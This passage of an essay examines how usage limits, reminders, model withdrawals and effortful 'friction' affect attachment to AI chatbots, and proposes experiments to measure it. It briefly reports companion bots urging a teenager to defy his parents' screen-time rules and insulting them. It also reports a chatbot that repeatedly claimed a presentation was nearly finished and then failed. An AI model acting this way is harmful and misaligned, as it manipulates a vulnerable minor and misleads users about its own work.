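It is unclear how many children would notice the limits. Bay City News' *Bay Area Legislators Introduce Bill to Protect Children From AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) cites the bill's supporters as saying that the average chatbot user spends 93 minutes a day with chatbots. That user would never reach a three-hour reminder or a two-hour daily limit. The one-hour session limit could interrupt them, but the law doesn't specify how long a break must last before a new session. The daily limit also applies to each company separately, so a child who has used up two hours with one company's companion could move to another's.

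Companies have adopted rules of their own. MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* describes the "gentle reminders" that ChatGPT began to show in long sessions in August 2025. OpenAI said it did not aim to hold people's attention, but according to Neowin's *ChatGPT will now remind users to take breaks in lengthy sessions*, it does track how often they return, as a sign of how valuable they find the service. If breaks refresh people's enjoyment, reminders could shorten sessions and bring people back more often. By that measure, this would look like success whether users were satisfied, dependent or attached.

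OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for under-18s in August 2026. It includes break reminders and, according to O'Leary's (2026) *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, protections that teenagers can't turn off. Parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. Character.AI, a large companion service, went further in late 2025. It announced a two-hour daily limit on open-ended chat for minors, which it would reduce over the following weeks before ending such chat altogether.

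The caps that adults meet most often are commercial limits on how many messages they can send on a given plan, and a more expensive plan raises or removes them. A cap may therefore lead the most attached users to pay more and casual users to go elsewhere, which is another case of screening.

Hardly any research has measured what these rules do to attachment. The nearest randomised evidence comes from *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), in which people either chatted with a companion or played word games daily for 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey (22 percent) said they had carried on at all, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players (62 percent). So a daily appointment with a companion doesn't automatically create a habit. But no group had unlimited access, so the study can't show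 whether restricting the chats made any difference. Stopping also doesn't rule out attachment, because people can remember fondly something they no longer use.

### Could reminders hurt lonely users?

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University dispute the reasoning behind the mandatory notices. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the opinion paper they published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They argue that people who seek out a chatbot for conversation already know what it is, so a reminder is unlikely to reduce the risk much.

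Reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot may also do harm. Someone who opens a companion app because they feel isolated could find the reminder painful in the middle of a difficult conversation. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, the two researchers suggest that the harm depends on the subject, and that the same reminder might matter less in a less emotional conversation. A reminder set to appear every three hours would appear regardless of what the user is discussing.

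The argument is plausible, but it comes from an opinion paper, not a trial. People can also know a fact without having it in mind, and Bores's case for the notice depends on that difference. According to Michigan State University (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves call for research on how reminders affect the way emotional dependence forms. A fair test would have to separate two messages that California's first law combined, because one could help while the other hurts. "Take a break" limits use, while "this is not a human" changes how people see the relationship.

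### When a company withdraws a model

The most severe limit is permanent removal. De Freitas and colleagues studied Reddit posts written after updates to Replika and ChatGPT, and found that some people reacted strongly. Boles reports that about 20 percent of the Replika posts that expressed attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". For ChatGPT the figure was 15 percent. Using such terms in a post does not amount to a diagnosis.

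Replika removed erotic roleplay as a protective measure after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The removal also affected adult subscribers in other countries, some of whom experienced it as a romantic rejection.

ChatGPT users protested too when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Some campaigned online to get the old model back, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. Users protested again when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. By then, users had to pay for GPT-4o and pick it from a menu, so the second protests came from a group that most casual users had already left.

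Such grief is good evidence that some people were attached, because many of them rejected a newer substitute that was free or cost no more. It doesn't show that rationing caused the attachment. They had grown fond of the model while they could use it, and they said they missed its warmth or its personality. Free users of GPT-4o had faced message caps, but so had people who never mourned it, and nobody compared how capped and uncapped users felt about the model before it disappeared.

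People's reactions to a removal may also overstate how attached they were before it. The women in North Carolina had no earlier attachment to their cookies, yet they wanted them more within minutes of losing eight. Some of the anger after an update could be reactance of this kind, which should fade as people get used to the replacement. Grief for a valued companion might last longer. De Freitas and colleagues examined only the 30 days after each update, which is too short to separate the two. A company planning to retire a model could separate them by asking a random sample of users how they felt about the model before the announcement, then following the same people for several months.

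### Who sets the limit, and whether people can predict it

Reactance depends on someone else taking a freedom away. A person who sets their own limit of an hour a day, and can change it, hasn't lost any freedom, so the limit should work without making the tool more tempting. This fits the phone trials, in which people chose to restrict themselves and used their apps less. The compulsory Chinese rule had no visible effect, but evasion and the missing information about age could explain that just as well as resentment.

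Limits on children are nearly always imposed by others, and a chatbot can increase a child's resentment of them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a related bill, quotes a newspaper's account of a 17-year-old who told companion bots that his parents restricted his screen time. One bot suggested that his parents "didn't deserve to have kids", and others urged him to fight their rules. The limit could then strengthen the child's bond with the chatbot, because the chatbot sides with him against the person who set it. SB 1119 requires companies to take steps against chatbots that encourage children to get around parental controls, but a bot could sympathise with a child without doing that.

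The predictability of a limit also matters. People can plan around quiet hours that begin at ten every night, and after a few weeks they may stop thinking of late evening as time for the tool. A cap that varies with server load gives them a reason to keep checking. In experiments, animals rewarded after an unpredictable number of attempts work persistently and keep trying long after the rewards stop. An early version of California's SB 243 would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals in companion chatbots, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final law left this out. If erratic caps worked like such rewards, people would open the app more often, but this could be a habit that involves little affection for the tool.

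Warning people about a loss may soften their reaction to it. OpenAI announced GPT-5 before releasing it, whereas Replika's change was abrupt. Negative posts rose less among ChatGPT users than among Replika users, but many Replika users had thought of their companion as a partner, which could explain the whole difference.

An experiment could separate the effects of choice and predictability by letting some people set their own daily cap and giving each of them two randomly chosen counterparts. Researchers would impose the same cap on one counterpart and give the other a cap with the same average that changed unpredictably from day to day. A group with no cap would show whether any of the limits mattered. After a month, the researchers would lift all the caps and offer everyone an equally good rival tool. Reactance theory predicts that people with imposed caps would want the original tool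 most while the caps lasted and lose interest once they ended. If weeks later these people still refused the rival more often than people who had never had a cap, rationing would have created an attachment that persisted without the caps.

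## How to tell better thinking from loyalty

If a demanding assistant has helped a student learn to argue, the student has good reason to stay with it. Turning down a rival assistant therefore doesn't prove that effort or scarcity has distorted the student's judgement. We would need to know whether the student would become less attached if the assistant got worse.

Two hypothetical students have used the same assistant for a year, and both would refuse an equally good rival. The company then switches to a cheaper model that misses half the weak arguments in their drafts, and both students' marks slip. One student works out why and leaves within a month, while the other blames the teachers and keeps recommending the assistant to friends. Their loyalty looked identical before the change, but only the first student's was justified, because it depended on how well the assistant worked.

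People whose loyalty to a tool is justified may still be slow to react when it gets worse. A student with a year of saved prompts may sensibly put up with a small decline, because they would lose more than they gained by leaving. People also can't react to a decline they can't see, and without independent marks they can't recognise an assistant that objects at random. A fair test therefore has to show people how good the tool is and make it easy to leave before counting who stays.

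Such a test still wouldn't show whether anyone's thinking had improved. The student who blames the teachers may have become a much better writer before the model changed. Researchers have to measure thinking and loyalty separately, and experiments on friction have rarely measured loyalty.

### Earning access to an AI writer

*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, October 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to separating useful effort from mere delay. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and other institutions, asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week, based on four summaries of evidence. Their assistant guided people without writing for them in "Teach-me" mode and wrote text on request in "Tell-me" mode.

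People in the Engage-to-Unlock group began in Teach-me while software checked their draft. Tell-me became available once the draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. Of the 107 people, 98 unlocked Tell-me.

Making people earn access also makes them wait for it, so any benefit might come from the wait. To check, Su and colleagues gave a time-matched group Tell-me without making them earn it. If one person took nine minutes to earn access, a partner in this group got it after nine minutes, whatever the partner had written by then. Of the 60 people who received access this way, 38 had not yet met the requirement, and 16 of those had an empty page.

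A third group had Tell-me from the start, as with a standard chatbot, and a fourth had no AI. Afterwards, everyone checked, without AI help, eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Half the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

| | Earned access | Time-matched access | Standard chatbot | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the AI | 7.70 | 5.40 | 3.35 | – |
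| Share of the essay copied from the AI | 27% | 25% | 47% | – |
| Minutes spent writing | 28.0 | 27.6 | 23.3 | 22.6 |
| Minutes spent checking | 17.4 | 20.3 | 22.2 | 21.0 |

With Engage-to-Unlock, people used the AI more but copied from it less. A company that counted messages might conclude that they had become more dependent, while a teacher who counted copied sentences might conclude the opposite.

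The people who earned access checked the passages fastest. Overall accuracy ranged from 62 to 66 percent across the four groups, and the differences were not significant. When people spotted a flaw, those who had earned access identified its type correctly 90 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the standard group. But across all the flawed passages, including those whose flaws people missed, the rates were 44 and 38 percent, and the difference was not significant.

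Su and colleagues suggest that early effort gave people a better grasp of the sources, which made checking quicker. This explanation fits poorly with the group without AI, who wrote everything themselves yet took 21 minutes to check the passages, about as long as people with the standard chatbot. Perhaps the tutor's questions helped more than the writing did. The people who earned access also saved no time overall, since they spent 4.8 minutes longer on writing than the standard group and 4.8 minutes less on checking.

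The tutor also makes the rise in messages hard to interpret. Its questions invite replies, and people who earned access to Tell-me sent 81 percent of their messages in Teach-me, which the standard group never had. Only 46 of the 98 who earned access to Tell-me used it. The others may have preferred to do their own writing, or they may have stayed in the mode that was already on because the software didn't switch automatically. A group that could choose either mode from the start would help separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of the requirement to earn access.

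The time-matched group had the tutor too, so it should be a better comparison. But Su and colleagues recruited this group in a second phase, so its members may have differed from the others from the start. A fault also stopped the timer at 20 minutes, so 14 people never got the access they were due. Others finished early or had partners who never earned access. In all, 34 of the group's 94 members never had the chance to use Tell-me, compared with 9 of the 107 people who had to earn it. This could explain why the time-matched group copied so little.

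People who earned access reported more effort than the standard group (5.15 against 4.47 out of 7), but they were not significantly more satisfied with their essays and did not score significantly higher on ownership. Effort justification would predict higher satisfaction, so this is weak evidence against it, at least for a single essay.

The ownership result seems to contradict Chen and Gero, who found that all six of their friction designs raised ownership, but the two studies asked different questions. Chen and Gero asked people whether they felt a strong sense of personal ownership, while Su and colleagues asked whether they would feel comfortable publishing the essay under their own name. A politician may be comfortable publishing a speech that someone else wrote. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) cites earlier research that found people may claim authorship of AI-generated text without feeling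 that it is theirs.

Comparing versions may also matter. Chen and Gero's participants tried ordinary ChatGPT and every friction design, so they could notice how little they had done with ChatGPT. Each person in the Engage-to-Unlock experiment tried only one version. A study of gratitude writing, *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), fits better with Chen and Gero's result. People attributed more ownership to the human writer when the AI only supported their writing than when it co-wrote with them, although they found the co-writing version more usable.

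Su and colleagues didn't ask people how they felt about the assistant or whether they would choose it again, so their results don't show whether friction produced attachment. Their method of matching waiting times is still valuable for research on attachment.

### Testing thinking

The most direct evidence of better thinking is what people can do later without the tool. A study could ask students to write an essay on a new topic, without AI, several weeks after they last used the assistant. The passage-checking task came too soon to test this, and it used the same sources as the original essay.

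The test also needs a comparison group that uses an unrestricted assistant, because people can learn from one too. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Lira and colleagues in which AI help improved people's later unaided writing when it gave them useful examples. The test measures whether students can do the work, but not how they feel about the assistant.

Researchers can test people's judgement while they use an assistant by planting errors in its answers and counting how many of those errors people reject. They also have to count the correct answers people reject, because people who rely too little on the assistant would otherwise appear to have good judgement.

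This works only where someone knows the right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is harder to detect in life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements. They distinguish reliance from trust, because people may rely on a tool just to save time or effort. A hurried student may accept errors from an assistant they neither like nor trust, so accepting a wrong answer isn't a sign of loyalty.

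With a small change, the same test could detect loyalty. Researchers could give people the same answers, errors included, and randomly label them as coming from their usual assistant or a rival. If people caught 8 in 10 errors when the answers carried the rival's name but only 5 in 10 when they carried their own assistant's, loyalty would probably be making them less careful.

### Testing loyalty

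A blind comparison removes the model's name. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, someone built a website that showed unlabeled pairs of answers, one from each model. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o*, the early posted results were split. But visitors chose whether to take the test and post their results, so the split can't show how many of the people who mourned GPT-4o would have picked it out.

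Surge AI ran a more controlled comparison of the two models, a double-blind test with 850 conversations and 490 paid evaluators. Hired evaluators can help establish which model people generally prefer, but a test of loyalty would require the mourners themselves to compare the models, with and without labels. If they preferred GPT-5's answers when they didn't know the source and GPT-4o's when they did, the name would be affecting their choice.

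If users consistently chose GPT-4o's answers in a blind test, that would show that they liked the answers, but not that the answers were good for them, since people also rate flattery highly. A blind test of single answers leaves out other things users may reasonably value, such as an assistant's memory of past projects.

For a more precise measure, researchers could ask each user for the smallest payment they would accept to use a rival tool for a month, then draw a payment at random. Anyone who asked for that amount or less would switch and receive the drawn sum. As with the bids for storage boxes, users would have good reason to answer honestly.

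Suppose a student asks for $30 to switch to a rival tool, would need two hours to rebuild saved prompts, and values an hour at $9. Rebuilding the prompts accounts for $18, which leaves $12 for attachment, habit and any doubts about the rival.

Ignoring a tool's errors can be sensible, so showing people those errors is an imperfect test of bias. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) used diaries, interviews and visits to study 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Among people who felt that AI had made them more capable, even serious errors did little to change how they used it.

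One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using AI because she credited it with much larger benefits, including helping her leave a religious cult. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in some investment advice was also unfazed, saying, "It isn't supposed to be reliable."

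These people may have been right to carry on, since one bad failure can matter less than a hundred small successes. But they were judging by how capable they felt, and Beacock and colleagues warn that such feelings may not lead to lasting ability. A fairer test would be to tell users how often their assistant and a rival make mistakes on their kind of work. If the rival makes half as many mistakes and switching takes no money or effort, someone who stays needs a reason other than accuracy.

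Researchers can also remove the friction and see what people do. Students who still draft first have made the practice their own, whereas those who go straight back to copying were only held back by the rule. Heavier use after the change is harder to interpret, because people may be fond of the tool, but it has also become easier to use.

### A questionnaire for attachment

Asking people how attached they are would be simpler than any of these tests. One recent questionnaire for this is the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI). Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, developed it from interviews with 52 people who had emotional ties to an AI, then tested it on 673 Chinese users. People rate 20 statements from 1 to 5, with five statements on each of four topics: whether the bond feels real, anxiety about losing the AI, confiding in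 it and caring for it, and romantic intimacy.

The answers were consistent with one another (overall reliability was 0.905 out of 1). People who saw AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23, those who saw it as a confidant averaged 3.59, and those who saw it as a friend, partner or family member averaged 4.17. This pattern is reassuring but unsurprising, because someone who calls an AI a friend will probably agree that the relationship feels real. More usefully, scores correlated more strongly with the share of people's conversations that were emotional (0.44) than with the time they spent with the AI each day (0.27), which supports treating attachment and amount of use as different things.

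The scale is poorly suited to writing assistants. Suppose a student would be distraught to lose an assistant, but has never confided in it, flirted with it or thought of the relationship as real. If the student gives 5 to all five statements about loss and 1 to the other 15, the average is 2.0, which is lower than the average for people who see AI as a tool. Chen and colleagues expect people who use AI only for tasks to cluster at the bottom of the scale. They also identified the four groups of statements using only people with some emotional bond, so the statements may work differently for everyone else.

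Researchers studying friction could use only the five statements about loss. They would need to add some reverse-worded statements, because Chen and colleagues dropped all of theirs, so people who tend to agree with anything will score highly.

The statements about confiding and caring count effort as part of the bond, so a design that made people tell the AI more about themselves could raise their scores even if they didn't care more about it. Chen and colleagues suggest that effort may strengthen a bond with an AI, as it can between people, and some of their interviewees had put time into training an AI to suit them. But they surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether the effort produced the bond or the bond led to the effort. A high score also can't show that someone is more attached to an AI than it deserves.

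### An experiment with three groups

A better experiment would compare no friction, useful friction, and empty friction that takes as long as the useful kind. Suppose students volunteer to write an essay a week for a 12-week term, all with the same assistant in the same mode. Researchers randomly assign each student to one of the three groups.

In the first group, the assistant answers at once. In the second, students must write a short position before it answers. In the third, students must copy out random letters before it answers. Each of them is paired with a student in the second group and copies for as long as that partner spent writing a position for the same essay. The partner writes each essay a day earlier, so the researchers know how long the copying should last.

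Copying letters should keep students from planning the essay, whereas a simple wait, like the one in the meal experiment, might not. Unlike holding down four keys, it also leaves students free to reuse the assistant's text. A pilot study would have to check that the two tasks felt equally burdensome, because tasks that take the same time can require different amounts of effort. The assistant would not see the students' positions, so its answers would be equally good for everyone. That would understate the value of a real assistant that comments on drafts, but it would keep differences in answer quality from explaining the results.

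After 12 weeks, every student writes an essay unaided, and markers grade it without knowing which group the student was in. Students also say how much they would need to be paid to switch to an equally good rival that has the same requirement and accepts their existing set-up. For another four weeks, half of each group uses a weaker model and sees independent marks for the work. Students would have to agree beforehand that the model might change, and these essays shouldn't count towards their grades. At the end, all the students answer the payment question again.

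| What friction does | Unaided essays | Payment to switch | Payment after the assistant gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic benefit only | Better with useful friction | Similar in all three groups | Falls equally in all three |
| Effort justification only | Similar in all three groups | Higher with both kinds of friction | Stays higher with both kinds |
| Both | Better with useful friction | Higher with both kinds of friction | Stays higher with both kinds |

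Helping students think better shouldn't by itself raise the payment they ask for, because the rival offers the same benefit. If only useful friction raised the payment, students would still be attached to the assistant beyond its usefulness, but more likely from pride in their work or gratitude than from a need to justify the chore. If students who copied letters asked for less than those with no friction, the chore would just have annoyed them.

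### How many people it would take

The increase in attachment may be small, so an experiment should be able to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, based on Pelled's estimates of the IKEA effect. If students' marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is 3 points.

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size, while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

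n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. With d = 0.3, the top of the fraction is about 15.7, the bottom is 0.09, and n is about 175 per group. Three groups would need about 525 people. Halving the difference to 0.15 would quadruple the number.

By the same formula, an experiment with 100 people in each group, about the size of Engage-to-Unlock, has only a 56 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3. Engage-to-Unlock found no significant difference in ownership, but it could have missed a modest effect.

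The last column of the table is harder to test because it requires comparing how much a decline in quality affects each group. With half of each group on the weaker model, detecting a 0.3 difference between those effects would take about four times as many people, or 700 per group. Comparing each student's second payment with their first could reduce that number considerably, but 175 per group might still be too few.

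The researchers also have to follow the students who quit. Suppose 175 students start with useful friction and 35 give up. The 140 who stay average 70 on the final essay, and the 35 who left would have averaged 55, so the average for all 175 is 67. If the group with no friction also averages 67 and nobody there quits, friction has not raised the average score. But comparing only the students who stayed with the no-friction group would show a gain of 3 points, the size of effect the experiment was designed to detect.

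The same error could make users look attached if casual users leave and only keen ones answer the survey. Engage-to-Unlock could have this problem too, because its analysis covers only people who completed the session.

Researchers should pay students for taking the final tests, whether or not they still use the assistant. Paying them to keep using it would hide which students friction had driven away. A student who had already left for a rival would be recorded as needing no payment to switch. If 20 percent of students were still likely to miss the final tests, the researchers would need to recruit about 219 per group to end up with 175. But a larger sample wouldn't correct the bias if the missing students differed from the rest, so keeping in touch with them would be better than replacing them.

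### Two hard cases

A statistician might spend 400 hours learning a difficult assistant, and then write a report in three hours with it but four with an easier rival. At present the difficult assistant is better for her because she knows how to use it. She would demand a high payment to switch, and may look like she is justifying her effort even though she has this practical reason to stay.

Suppose six weeks of practice with the rival would take her 30 extra hours and bring her time down to two and a half hours per report. If she writes 100 reports a year, she would make up those hours after 60 reports, or about seven months. If she retires in three months, she never would, and staying is sensible.

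Suppose a user has spent 400 hours learning a difficult assistant. To separate skill from bias, researchers could pay her for the practice and then let her choose between that assistant and an easier one. They could also ask her which one a beginner should learn, since a beginner wouldn't have her practice. If she recommends the easier one, her loyalty probably comes from her skill with the difficult one. If she insists that beginners put in 400 hours too, she may be defending her effort or her status. But she may also know that the difficult assistant does better on rare, complicated problems, so a fair comparison would have to include some.

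The other case is a student whose marks for unaided work rise from 55 to 68 during a term with an assistant that requires drafts. By the end, he argues with anyone who criticises it, dismisses a report of its errors and wants $40 to switch to a rival with the same requirement. His writing has still improved, but the improvement doesn't justify his partisanship.

He may be giving the assistant too much credit, though. If similar students without the requirement gained 9 points over the same term, most of his 13 points probably came from a term of writing essays. The other 4 could be chance, since he is only one student. Only the group averages can show how much the requirement usually adds.

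His loyalty to the assistant harms his thinking if he catches fewer errors in answers under its name than in answers under a rival's. He has then learned to write better but become a poorer judge of this one source. Catching as many errors under both names would suggest that he can be loyal and still judge the answers well. His teacher might preserve the improvement in his writing without strengthening the bond by asking him to write his drafts on paper before he opens any assistant.
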